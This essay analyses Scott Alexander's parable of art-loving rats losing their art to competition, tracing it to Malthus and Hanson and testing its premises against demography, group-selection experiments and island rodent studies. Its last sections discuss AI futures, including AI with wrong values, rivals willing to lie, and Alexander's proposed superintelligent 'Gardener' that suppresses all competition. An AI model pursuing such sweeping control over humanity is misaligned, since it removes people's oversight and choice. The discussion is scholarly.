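# Scott Alexander's Parable of the Rats on an Island

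## The story and its roots in Malthus and Hanson

The parable of the rats on an island is a thought experiment about how competition can make competitors lose things they care about. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, told it in his essay *Meditations on Moloch*, published on his site Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. Art-loving rats settle a rich island, breed until it is full, and then lose their art, because rats who spend that time finding food instead survive slightly better. The story draws on two older arguments: Thomas Malthus's 1798 claim that population growth always strains the food supply, and the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that our distant descendants will be poor again and that the present age of plenty is a brief exception.

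### The rats

Alexander asks the reader to imagine being one of the first rats on an untouched island full of edible plants. The rats are clever, like those in the children's story about the rats of NIMH, and they spend their time lounging, eating and composing great works of art. Each rat lives long, mates and has a dozen children, who each have a dozen more. After a few generations the island has ten thousand rats. This is its carrying capacity, the largest population its food and space can sustain, and from then on part of every generation must die. Alexander doesn't say how large a part, but his figures roughly imply it. If every couple has twelve young and the population holds steady, ten of the twelve die before breeding.

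At this point a sect of rats gives up art and spends the time scrounging. Its members have no more young than their neighbours, but they die slightly less often. Over the generations the artists disappear, and any sect that tries to revive art goes extinct within a few generations. Even a tiny survival advantage is enough. Suppose that a hundred of the ten thousand rats belong to the artless sect, that children keep their parents' habits, and that the sect's young survive 1 per cent more often than the rest. The ratio of artless rats to artists then grows by 1 per cent a generation, and after about 920 generations only 1 per cent of the island's rats are artists. With a 5 per cent advantage, this takes about 190 generations. Biologists call this process selection, in which a population changes because some inherited or copied traits leave more successors than others, even if no individual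 rat changes its mind about art.

Alexander starts with art, then gives other examples. One sect, worried about crowding, limits itself to two children per couple, and its more numerous enemies wipe it out. This happens much faster than in the art example. If the sect's young die at the same rate as everyone else's, it shrinks to a sixth of its size each generation, so a thousand rats are gone in four generations. Another sect takes up cannibalism, gains an advantage from it, and spreads to the whole island.

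Rat scientists then predict that the island's nut stores will soon run out. A few sects try to eat at a sustainable rate, but their more selfish cousins outcompete them. The nuts run out, most of the rats die, and the cycle starts over. Rats who campaign to end the cycle lose ground to cousins who use that time to compete and eat. Alexander passes over a difference between this episode and the loss of art. The rats who gave up art got a better chance of living in return, whereas most of the winners here starve too, because they have eaten through a shared store that no sect could protect alone.

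Alexander introduces the story as the Malthusian trap "at its extremely pure theoretical limits", not as natural history. He grants that real evolution is not quite so Malthusian, without giving the reasons there. How far the story's premises hold in the real world is a separate dispute.

### Moloch and the multipolar trap

The rats are the fourth of the essay's fourteen examples of what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, a situation in which competitors each gain by giving up something they value, and all end up worse off. The first three are the prisoner's dilemma (two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, yet both do worse if both betray), an auction in which someone ends up paying ten dollars for a one-dollar bill, and fish farmers who pollute the lake they share. The six after the rats are sweatshops, families who take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good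 schools, the spread of farming, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes and regulation to lure business. The last four are college education, scientific publishing, corporate welfare and the US Congress. In these, competition is too weak to push anyone down to subsistence, an income just high enough for a population to replace itself, and Alexander sees mostly waste that nobody can stop.

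Alexander uses evolution on the island as the model for his other examples, and he applies it directly to the next one. A factory owner might like to pay his garment workers more, but rivals with lower costs would then bankrupt him. Firms in an intensely competitive industry therefore give up every value except profit, much as the rats give up every value except competing.

Almost every example ends with a solution that is easy from what Alexander calls the god's-eye view, the view of someone who could set everybody's behaviour at once, but that nobody within the system can bring about. The rats should keep their numbers comfortably low, but a rat who tries this alone only leaves more room for the others. Alexander's starkest example involves no scarcity. In an imaginary country, every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all must unite to kill anyone who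 disobeys, speaks out or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the arrangement but keeps it going, because whoever stops first dies. The rats are arguably in a worse position than these citizens. If the whole country stopped on the same morning, nobody would have a reason to start again, whereas a truce among rats would have to hold against every later sect that gained by breaking it.

The Moloch of the title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", published in 1956. The name is biblical and traditionally associated with child sacrifice. Ginsberg opens the poem's second part by asking what broke open the skulls of the best minds of his generation and ate their brains, and SparkNotes notes that the answer is "Moloch". EBSCO's *Howl by Allen Ginsberg* describes the figure as a symbol of capitalism and the military-industrial complex. Alexander thinks capitalism is a large part of Moloch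 but doesn't account for everything in the poem. He uses Moloch to represent the pull of multipolar traps in general, which keeps a world that everyone hates going. His Moloch offers the ancient bargain of power in exchange for throwing what you love most into the fire. Alexander doesn't believe Moloch exists, and treats the system as an agent to show how far it is from being one.

### Malthus and the society of equals

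The Malthusian trap takes its name from an English clergyman and economist. Thomas Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), started from two premises: people need food, and "the passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is. From the United States he took the figure that a population with plenty to eat doubles every twenty-five years. Food could not keep up. The most he would allow was that Britain might add, every twenty-five years, as much again as it already produced. Population would then grow by multiplication and food by addition or, in his terms, in a geometrical and an arithmetical ratio. He started from seven million people:

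| Years | Population if nothing checks it | People the food can support | Left without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 7 million | none |
| 25 | 14 million | 14 million | none |
| 50 | 28 million | 21 million | 7 million |
| 75 | 56 million | 28 million | 28 million |
| 100 | 112 million | 35 million | 77 million |

Malthus knew that the last column could never exist. Something must keep the population within its food supply, and he identified two checks that do this. The preventive check is foresight, which leads people to put off marriage because they fear they cannot support a family. The positive check acts on people already born, especially the children of the poor, who die from lack of proper food and care. He thought both checks could be reduced to misery or vice, and he expected the vice from people who put off marriage.

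In Malthus's account, prosperity leads to population growth, which then ends the prosperity. Food that kept seven million people comfortable must soon feed seven and a half or eight million. Wages fall, food prices rise, and couples stop marrying. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to clear and manure more land until the food supply catches up. Once labourers are tolerably comfortable again, families grow and the cycle repeats. Living standards rise and fall, but Malthus held that the poor never rise above subsistence for long.

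Malthus aimed the argument at William Godwin, a political philosopher who blamed nearly all vice on human institutions, above all property. Godwin looked forward to a society of equals in which nobody would worry about food and everyone would be free to think. In his tenth chapter, Malthus grants him almost all of this. He supposes that war has stopped in Britain, the great cities are gone, and every house is clean and airy. People willingly share the harvest according to need, and couples stay together only as long as they choose. Since no one would worry about feeding a child, he thinks hardly one woman in a hundred would reach twenty-three without a family.

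The population doubles in twenty-five years. By ploughing up the pastures and all but giving up meat, the islanders barely manage to double their food. They cannot do it again, and after another twenty-five years twenty-eight million people have to share food for twenty-one million. People pick the corn before it is ripe, or hide more than their share. Nobody sends provisions to the mother of a large family any more. A few people stay benevolent for a while, but they too give in to self-love. The islanders call a convention and reinvent institutions that Godwin wanted to abolish. They establish private property, with penalties up to death for violating it, and marriage, or at least some duty on every man to support his own children. Those born after the land is divided find that others own everything, and must sell their labour for whatever the owners will give. The community of equals has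 become one of proprietors and labourers, and Malthus insists that neither bad laws nor any original depravity caused the change. On his cautious figures, all the vices return within fifty years. If the population doubled every fifteen years, as he had heard it did in the back settlements of America, they would return in less than thirty.

Malthus's story closely resembles the parable of the rats, and both are set on an island. Both begin with plenty, which lets the population grow until there is too little food. Hunger then ends what plenty had made possible, whether that is Godwin's free play of thought or the rats' art. But Malthus's islanders change in a way that the rats need not. The same people who were generous become selfish when food runs short. Presumably they could become generous again if it came back, since Malthus holds that plenty "cherished and invigorated" their benevolence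 in the first place. He does not describe a sect of selfish islanders who leave more children than the generous ones do.

Alexander adds selection between types, which changes how much we can expect from prudence. Malthus sees the preventive check at work in every rank of English society. On the rats' island, the prudent are the sect that has two young per couple, and selection eliminates them.

Malthus came closest to describing selection in his third chapter, on the herding peoples who overran the Roman Empire. He wrote that when hungry tribes met, the contest was "a struggle for existence". He reasoned that many tribes must have perished while others grew powerful and sent out new bands, until a hardened people who delighted in war held the land from the borders of China to the Baltic. Malthus used the passage to show that scarcity drove the migrations. He drew no lesson about which kinds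 of character last, though a reader who knows Darwin can see selection in his account.

### Hanson's dream time

That lesson is central to Robin Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter about colonists spreading between the stars a million years from now. By then technology has stopped improving, everyone has much the same machines, and no government can reach the frontier. Colonists who use resources for luxuries instead of faster growth or the next launch fall behind. After enough generations, only the quickest strategies remain at the leading edge, where life is as hard as it is for most wild animals. Far behind the edge the pressure is weaker, and Hanson allows that some colonists may stay put and live by more or less arbitrary habits. The result depends on personalities that stay stable across generations, many generations of colonization, and enough variety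 for competition to select from. Hanson gave the whole scenario at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He added that even those at the frontier can find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives.

Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) is a short essay on how such descendants will look back on us. It rests on a calculation about income growth. Wealth per head has risen lately only because income has grown faster than population. If income doubled just once a century, it would grow over a million years by a factor of about 10^3010, which Hanson gives as 10^3000. It would grow by a factor of 10^70, some 10^70 being the number of atoms in our galaxy, after roughly 23,000 years.

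In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, Hanson makes the same point with a smaller number. He argues that for the economy to grow by a factor of 10^200, every atom within a million light years would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. The Econlib writer answered with a hypothetical universe that holds one person and a virtual-reality machine good enough to make that person a god. This is a fair reply about how well one person might live on few atoms, but it is weaker against a population that keeps growing.

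Hanson thinks population can keep growing. Richer nations do have fewer children, but in *This is the Dream Time* he points to groups that grow much faster than their neighbours, such as Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons. Unless strong central controls prevent it, he expects such groups to outgrow the economy over the long run and pull income per head back to near subsistence. These groups correspond to the swarming rats in Alexander's story, and everyone else to the sect that stopped at two. Hanson is untroubled by this, and writes that our descendants will still be "basically happy".

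Hanson took the phrase "dream time" from Aboriginal belief, in which what happens in the dreamtime establishes a society's values, symbols and laws. He applies it to the present era, when wealth cushions people who act on beliefs and values that do not help them survive or reproduce. People have small families when they could afford large ones, buy medicine that doesn't make them healthier, and spend all day surrounded by music and stories, which their ancestors heard only occasionally around a campfire. He calls much of this delusion. He also guesses that our descendants will write tragedies about dreamtime advocates who saw the long, slow, adaptive ages coming, were horrified, and tried in vain to prevent them.

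Five years later Alexander agreed that this is the dream time. He compared it to a whale carcass sinking to the barren sea floor, where the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply. He also compared it to some of the rats who had given up art for cannibalism landing on a new and much larger island, where they could live in peace and create masterpieces again. This second comparison is hard to reconcile with his claim, earlier in the essay, that a value sacrificed in such a race is "gone forever", since these rats take up art again as soon as they have food to spare.

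In Alexander's account, abundance ends when technology can create new agents very quickly and so fill any island, however large. One of the two endings he fears is a world of emulations, minds copied from human brains into software, which multiply, compete and edit themselves until even the desire for art, philosophy, science and love is gone. He calls this Hanson's nightmare, adding that Hanson himself doesn't call it a nightmare but "I think he's wrong". Hanson had written that he was neither praising nor criticizing his own frontier, and that whether it repelled him must depend on the other realistic options. The two men expect roughly the same poverty. For Hanson it seems to matter most that the poor can be happy, while Alexander focuses on what they no longer make. Near the end, he writes that rats racing to fill an island do not even leave a small preserve where a few could go on producing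 artwork.

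## Does competition remove art? The argument premise by premise

Alexander tells the story in a few paragraphs, and it is easy to accept it whole. But the rats lose their art only if five things are true of the island:

1. The rats' numbers grow until food or space runs out.
2. Making art lowers a rat's chance of surviving and does nothing to help it leave young.
3. Young rats keep their parents' habits.
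4. Nobody can make the other rats hold back.
5. Competition is so tight that even a small handicap is fatal to a sect in the end.

The story also combines three processes, of which only the loss of art depends on all five premises. The sect that stops at two young per couple would lose ground even on a half-empty island, provided its young copy their parents and survive no better than their neighbours' young. Ten thousand identical rats would still exhaust the nuts if each gained by eating now and none could guard a share for later. So an objection to the argument about art may not show that the nuts would last, and fencing the nut trees might not prevent the loss of art.

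The island also fills much faster than art disappears. Two founders whose descendants have twelve young per couple multiply sixfold each generation, so the fifth generation would number 2 × 6^5 = 15,552, and the island is full. For the artless sect to grow from 1 per cent of the island's rats to 99 per cent, the number of artless rats per artist must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With a survival advantage of *s*, this takes ln 9,801 / ln(1 + *s*) generations, which is roughly 190 at 5 per cent and 920 at 1 per cent. For people, at twenty-five years a generation, that would be nearly 5,000 and about 23,000 years respectively.

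Alexander also writes that any sect that revives art dies out within a few generations, which would require art to be a severe handicap. If the handicap were slight, art would disappear slowly. A hundred revivalists shrinking by 5 per cent a generation would last about ninety generations. To die out in five, they would have to shrink by about 60 per cent each generation.

### Growth and inheritance

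Human beings are a counterexample to the claim that populations always grow to the limit of their resources. *Escaping Malthus*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, draws on surveys of 2.3 million women in the developing world, where fertility more than halved while living standards more than doubled. Births still rose in good times and fell in bad ones, roughly as Malthus would have expected, but long-run growth led women to have fewer children and to have them later.

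In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Bret Devereaux (2025) argues more broadly that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises, but that all of the premises are at least a little wrong. Malthus lived at the start of a transition in which death rates fall first and birth rates only later, and he took the rapid population growth of those years to be normal. Earlier farming societies grew slowly. Better techniques, trade, mills or draught animals could give them what Devereaux calls "headroom", and a plague, an invasion or another invention often arrived before they had used it up. Devereaux finds Malthusian pressures in history, most visibly in the rise in European wages after the Black Death. But he notes that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, which is hard to reconcile with a world stuck at its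 carrying capacity.

This matters most for the slow process. If selection needs hundreds of generations at the limit to remove art, a society that keeps finding room to grow may never spend that long there. But unless artists become more common again in the good times, the loss resumes where it left off when the society returns to the limit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that low birth rates are temporary. People evolved to want sex and to care for children, but few strongly want as many descendants as possible. If technology and society stopped changing, Bostrom expects that people would evolve such a desire, or an instinctive aversion to birth control. A culture of large families might become dominant even sooner, and the fast-growing religious groups Hanson describes look like early examples. Devereaux and Hanson disagree less than they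 seem to, because Devereaux is considering centuries and Hanson a million years.

How soon such groups take over depends on how many of their children stay. A group with ten children per couple grows fivefold each generation if all of them stay, but only replaces itself if four in five leave for an ordinary life. The artless rats could lose their young too. Suppose that 5 per cent of their young take up art and that no artist's young give it up. The sect then dwindles despite a 5 per cent survival advantage, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. In Alexander's story, no artless rat takes up art for long, which is odd given that the rats once loved it.

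### What art costs and what it brings

Alexander's rats get nothing for their masterpieces, whereas peacocks get mates for their tails. In *Waste is good*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (1999) explains that if peahens consistently prefer long, bright tails, a gene that helps a peacock survive can reach the next generation only if the peacock also has such a tail. Sexual selection can therefore be stronger than selection for survival.

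Suppose that art works in the same way. The artless rats still survive 5 per cent better, but each surviving artist leaves 6 per cent more young. This small mating advantage is enough to reverse the parable's ending. The number of artless rats per artist now falls by about 0.9 per cent a generation (a factor of 1.05/1.06). Even if artists had dwindled to 1 per cent of the island's rats, they would make up 99 per cent of the population after some 970 generations.

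Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this kind of display in a technologically advanced future. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but emulations could reproduce by copying themselves. Second, advanced minds might have less wasteful ways to prove their worth. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make an extravagant show unnecessary. Third, an extravagant display need not be worth having. Bostrom's example is the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, whose chiefs competed by destroying great quantities of wealth in public. He leaves open whether future signals would be worth having.

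Only the last of these reasons applies to the island, because rats mate and have no auditors. It is still a real limit, but mate choice would preserve whatever impresses a mate, which might fall well short of the great works Alexander had in mind.

Art could also survive if it takes few resources away from survival. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) models an economy in which food limits the population, as Malthus thought, but people enjoy other things too. In the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, they call food "bread" and the rest "circuses", pure entertainment with "absolutely no impact on survival". Better technology can then leave everyone at subsistence for bread while the supply of circuses keeps growing. Devereaux makes a similar point about the ancient world. Two people may each get 3,000 calories a day, one in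 a house with a tiled roof, good pottery and aqueduct water, and the other in a thatched mud hut with no pottery. A simple Malthusian analysis treats their societies as the same.

But the problem returns if tastes are inherited. If a family could spend its circus time producing bread, it would raise more children, who would inherit its tastes and do the same. Entertainment escapes this pressure only to the extent that the time and materials it uses could not have gone into food. For example, a rat can compose in its head while it digs for roots without gathering less food.

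### Can the rats restrain one another?

The rats might try to stop this by agreement. If they hold the island in common, they can limit how much each may eat and punish anyone who eats more. If they divide it into plots, a sect can keep its own numbers down and live comfortably on an otherwise crowded island, as long as its neighbours respect the boundary. Malthus's islanders used much the same remedies when their food ran short.

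Without some such arrangement, restraint rarely evolves. Before 1966, serious biologists such as Vero Wynne-Edwards believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the flaw using foxes and rabbits. A fox that has fewer cubs leaves more rabbits uneaten, but the cubs of unrestrained foxes also eat those rabbits. Restraint can spread only if C/B < F_ST, where C is what a restrained animal loses by its restraint, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between the animal and its neighbours.

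Yudkowsky describes a simulation that only just meets this condition. Altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3 per cent, all-altruist groups are twice as fit as selfish ones, and each group has 25 members. Newcomers from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. With these settings, altruists and egoists coexist. If the groups have 50 members instead, or if altruism reduces fitness by 6 per cent, the egoists take over completely.

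In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade artificially created the conditions for group selection. He kept separate populations of flour beetles and chose which would found the next round, favouring large populations in one line and small ones in another. After nine rounds, the populations averaged 178 beetles in the first line and 20 in the second, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). According to Yudkowsky, the adults in the second line ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of breeding less.

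Yudkowsky takes this as a warning against expecting nature to produce the solution we find attractive, and that seems right for the small populations. The other half of the experiment is more encouraging, because Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism was lower among the beetles Wade had selected for large populations, even though eating a neighbour's young presumably still benefited the individual.

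William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, got an even clearer result with hens. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell, because the best layers succeeded by attacking their cage-mates. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, egg production rose by 160 per cent in six generations, according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that mortality among the group-selected hens fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth.

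Wade and Muir chose which groups would breed from outside the competition. The rats have no such outsider, so they would have to police one another, and Yudkowsky grants that evolved enforcement mechanisms "change the game entirely". A limit on births could last as the rules do in Alexander's country of electric shocks, and the rats would have less reason to hate it. But they would need to act early, because ten defiant rats who multiplied sixfold each generation would have 2,160 great-grandchildren.

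### Rodents on real islands

Alexander expects any "leaner, meaner" sect to take over the island. Studies of real island rodents show how crowding affects body size, reproduction and aggression, though they can't show anything about art. *The Island Syndrome in Rodent Populations* (Adler and Levins, 1994) reviewed the literature and found that island rodents often differ from their mainland relatives in the same ways. They live at higher and steadier densities, survive better, grow heavier, have fewer young and fight less.

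Later work supports the part about size. Duke Today (2015) reports that the biologists Paul Durst and Louise Roth analysed more than 1,000 rodent populations and found extreme body size 17 times more likely to evolve on islands than elsewhere. Russell, Ringler and colleagues (2011), in *The island syndrome and population dynamics of introduced rats*, compared black rats on two atolls in the Mozambique Channel. Juan de Nova has cats and many other introduced species, and Europa has few. Europa's forest had about 65 rats per hectare in summer, compared with 26 on Juan de Nova. Males matured at about 122 grams on Europa and 88 on Juan de Nova. The number of adults on Europa stayed constant through the year, which doesn't look much like Alexander's boom-and-bust cycle, although the density estimates cover only one year.

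The usual explanation for the smaller litters involves no altruism, though they might look like a victory for the sect that limits its births. According to *The blue lizard spandrel and the island syndrome*, animals on a crowded island do better by putting more into growth and having fewer, larger young. Alexander's figures are consistent with this. With twelve young per couple and a steady population, one in six survives to breed. A couple with eight young would do just as well if one in four survived. A couple with two would need both to survive, so Alexander's sect would still lose.

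The evidence on aggression is mixed. Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022), in *How to behave when marooned*, list studies in which island voles, deer mice and house mice were less aggressive than mainland ones. In one study of deer mice, the difference disappeared in later generations, which suggests that it came from crowding rather than inheritance. Lizards on an islet off the Greek island of Skyros, however, were more likely to attack juveniles and more aggressive towards other adults. The researchers attribute this to scarce food and high numbers, which encourage cannibalism. *No island-effect on glucocorticoid levels for a rodent from a near-shore archipelago* describes white-footed mice in the Thousand Islands that show no island syndrome and are no more abundant than mainland mice.

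Crowding doesn't reliably favour the most aggressive animals. Adler and Levins think a shortage of predators explains much of the island syndrome, and Alexander's island also appears to have no predators. His rats should perhaps have become heavier and less aggressive, at least until the food ran out.

### How much margin competition leaves

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, answered Alexander's fourteen examples one by one, mostly by pointing out how much better things have turned out. Most people in Malthusian traps still have lives outside work, he writes, and most countries keep military spending to a reasonable share of their economies. In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he agrees that perfect competition would destroy everything except whatever wins the competition. Since plenty of other things remain, he concludes that real competition is imperfect. Few real markets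 come close to what economists call perfect competition, in which there are many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full information, and the price falls to the cost of making one more unit.

The survival of art today is weak evidence on its own, because a slow loss is hard to see while it is happening. With a 1 per cent survival advantage for the artless sect, artists would still make up about 94 per cent of the rats after 190 generations. Mowshowitz's other point is harder to answer: people had much of value before they escaped the Malthusian trap. Devereaux puts the age of our species at about 300,000 years, or some 12,000 generations. If art had reduced our ancestors' survival by even 1 per cent, with no offsetting benefit, selection at the Malthusian limit could have removed it about thirteen times over. Our ancestors spent some of that time spreading into empty land,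 where the pressure was lower. Even so, it seems likely that art had benefits that offset any harm to survival, or that competition was usually too weak to remove it.

Alexander names four things that hold competition back. The first is excess resources, as in the period of plenty that Hanson calls the dream time. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and even the most zealous sect can't have more than one baby per woman every nine months. The third is that markets and elections partly reward serving human values. An Ethiopian coffee plantation competing desperately with its rivals must still grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer working conditions that Ethiopians will accept. The fourth is coordination, meaning agreements and some way to enforce them, from national laws to students shunning classmates who cheat.

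Alexander considers coordination the only good reason for hope, since the other restraints can fail without anyone choosing it. He expects that the plantations would use a pesticide that raised yields but made customers ill if neither the customers nor the government knew. Mowshowitz replies that poisons don't keep making their way into the coffee. Alexander could answer that regulators and courts deserve much of the credit, but that would only show that coordination is more common than the parable suggests.

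The rats have almost none of these protections. Their island is full, and they have no laws and no customers or voters to please. The only protection left is the physical limit on how little a rat can eat and how fast it can breed. The island illustrates unchecked competition well, but it is a poor guide to how often people have had to live that way. Mowshowitz, though optimistic, doesn't expect the protections that have worked so far to hold against artificial general intelligence (AI able to do whatever people can) or any other very powerful optimization process.

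## Are values destroyed or only set aside?

Alexander writes that after a while no rat composes any art. The rats may have stopped caring about art, or they may care as much as ever but be too busy looking for food. Alexander doesn't say which. Rats who have only set art aside will take it up again once they have time, as his castaway cannibals do on their larger island.

Selection acts on what the rats do. A rat that longs to compose but scrounges as hard as the rats in the artless sect survives as often as they do, so only by chance does the longing spread or die out. It might persist for thousands of generations if young rats inherit it like fur colour, but it would probably be gone in one or two if they pick it up by hearing their elders' music.

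### Copying and editing minds

Alexander doesn't expect the rats' successors to get their chance, because he thinks technology will remove the limits on competition. Stimulants and tracking devices would let a slave owner drive people harder, and a robot needs no sleep at all. Once robots can do everything that someone with an IQ of 80 can do, better and cheaper, nobody has a reason to employ that person, and Alexander expects the threshold to rise until it passes everyone. People without wages have little to spend, so markets stop serving their wishes. Laws and agreements also fail if one superintelligence has more power than everyone else combined.

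Alexander worries most about the copying of minds. Quiverfull, a Christian movement for very large families, has calculated that if it began with 2 per cent of the population and averaged eight children to everyone else's two, it would make up half the population within three generations. Alexander doubts that this will happen, because so many of the movement's children leave it. But a copied mind would start with all of its original's convictions, and nobody would have to raise it for eighteen years.

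Editing could remove even a rat's secret longing. A wish that nobody acts on presumably still takes up some attention, so an emulated mind might work slightly faster without it. In Alexander's worst case, the emulations finally give up consciousness too, so no one remains who could want the lost values back.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom had described both kinds of loss ten years earlier. In the scenario he calls the mindless outsourcers, uploads can buy and sell parts of minds. An upload that hires a specialist module to do its accounts doesn't need to know arithmetic. It may go on to hire one module to put its thoughts into words and another to manage its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves fall behind. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so the pressure to conform grows. The result could be a rich and complex economy in which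 nobody is conscious.

Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological people, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on silicon or in a brain. He also allows that the outsourcing might stop before such minds disappear. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and the most efficient bundle might be about as complex as a human mind, though he sees no good reason to count on this.

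In his other scenario, all work and no fun, the workers stay conscious but spend their lives doing drab, repetitive labour, trying to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games and parenting no longer bring any advantage. These workers might still wish for a holiday and one day get it. The outsourcers' society could not recover that way, because it contains no one who could wish for one.

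Either change could come quickly. According to Bostrom, a population of uploads could double in days or less. At one doubling every two days, a single upload would become more than eight billion in 66 days. No economy could grow as fast, and a guaranteed income for every copy would soon bankrupt whoever offered it. Even if colonists spread in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

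Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and hobbies "eudaemonic", and he distinguishes two ways rivals could outcompete them. The rivals might gradually take everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep all they have, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose they start with 99 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year while their rivals' grows by 2 per cent. After about 930 years they own only 1 per cent of the total, but they are more than 10,000 times as rich as when they started.

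Bostrom calls even this a disaster, because the rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to more meaningful purposes. The survivors would hardly feel it as a disaster. He is counting the good lives that nobody gets to live, and moral philosophers disagree about whether those are a loss. The rats are worse off, because their island never holds more than ten thousand of them, so a shrinking share of artists means fewer artists and eventually none.

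### Copying the winner's strategy

If art-lovers can do whatever their rivals do, they need not lose even their share. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano assumes that whatever an AI with the wrong values might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous. The humans would end up with about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for any purpose. On the island, an art-loving sect would scrounge as ruthlessly as the others until it was secure, and only then go back to composing. If it began with 30 per cent of the food, it would finish with about 30 per cent.

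The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then win with the same method. They can't both win, so the second player has no such method.

The researcher Carl Shulman had already estimated in 2012 how much this sort of patience would slow a civilization down. He imagined two civilizations that start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Each side's probes must carry an artificial intelligence and enormous stores of data. Instructions to start building happy lives once the colonizing is over might add one part in a billion to that data, and Shulman suggests they might slow a probe by as little as one part in a trillion. At that rate,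 the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts traveled ten billion light years. Light covers that gap in less than four days.

The gap stays this small because the universe is expanding, so probes can only reach galaxies within a few billion light years. If they could keep reaching new galaxies forever, even an advantage of a trillionth would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones. Error-correcting codes would keep the probes' instructions intact on the way, so the exact copying that Alexander fears would protect a value in this case.

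Readers of Shulman's post doubted that anyone would have the foresight and self-control for this, and one pointed out that settlers might have to spend everything they had on defence. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human being who has it. On defence, he could say only that stars are very far apart and that settlers could at least use their resources quickly. The doubt about defence seems more serious. The rats never stop competing, because births continue after the island is full, so a rat that waits until it can safely compose will wait all its life. Setting a value aside and returning to it later requires competition to end or at least ease, and the winners must then keep what they have won.

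People may also be bad at copying strategies. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai told Christiano that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would not, and that an AI that defers to them will carry out those mistakes. People may not even understand a subtle strategy well enough to use it. Christiano shares some of this worry, and is particularly concerned that people will hand their resources to an AI with the wrong values because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

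### Rivals who would refuse a truce

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this question in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects machines to beat people at almost all labour in the long run, but human values could still direct the machines, as the parents' values direct the guard. A rat, by contrast, has to do its own scrounging, so an hour spent on art is usually an hour not spent finding food.

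Carlsmith also thinks Alexander's essay conflates two problems. In the first, as in an arms race, everyone would like to stop, but they have no way to enforce promises. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help provide one. In the second, one side wants the very thing that ruins the others. Carlsmith, too, calls such agents locusts. They value growth and consumption for their own sake, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paper clips would agree with art-lovers that neither side should burn it, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxy.

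Strategy-stealing can fail against locusts because art-lovers who copied them would use up the resources they were saving for art. Carlsmith writes that it can also fail against a rival that is willing to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering, that has no frail human bodies to protect, or that doesn't care whether its successors share its values.

One way to apply Carlsmith's distinction to the rats is to ask whether every sect would accept an enforceable truce. They would surely accept one over the nuts, since most of them starve otherwise. A sect that gave up art only to stay alive would probably accept one over art as well. If every rat composed for an hour a day, no sect would gain on the others, and about as many rats would survive as before. But after enough generations without art, the sect's descendants may see no point in that hour, so a truce over art would offer them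 nothing.

Whether the rats could accept a limit on births depends on why they have large families. Parents who want twelve young because they expect ten to die could settle for two that live, but a sect that wants as many descendants as possible, however miserable, could not accept a limit. Cannibals might stop eating other rats if each of them ran a fair risk of being eaten, but a strong sect that ate only its neighbours would have to be stopped by force.

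### A gardener over the universe

Alexander is prepared to use force. He writes that the opposite of a trap is a garden, where a single gardener decides what grows and what is removed. He rejects smaller gardens. He thinks a monarch has no rivals to outdo, but the whole country then follows one man's whims. (Several readers replied that monarchs compete constantly to keep the support of their generals and officials.) A country that walls itself off must still keep up with foreign armies, businesses and diseases, or spend more and more on the wall. He therefore wants a Gardener over the entire universe, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is far enough ahead of everyone else to suppress competition permanently.

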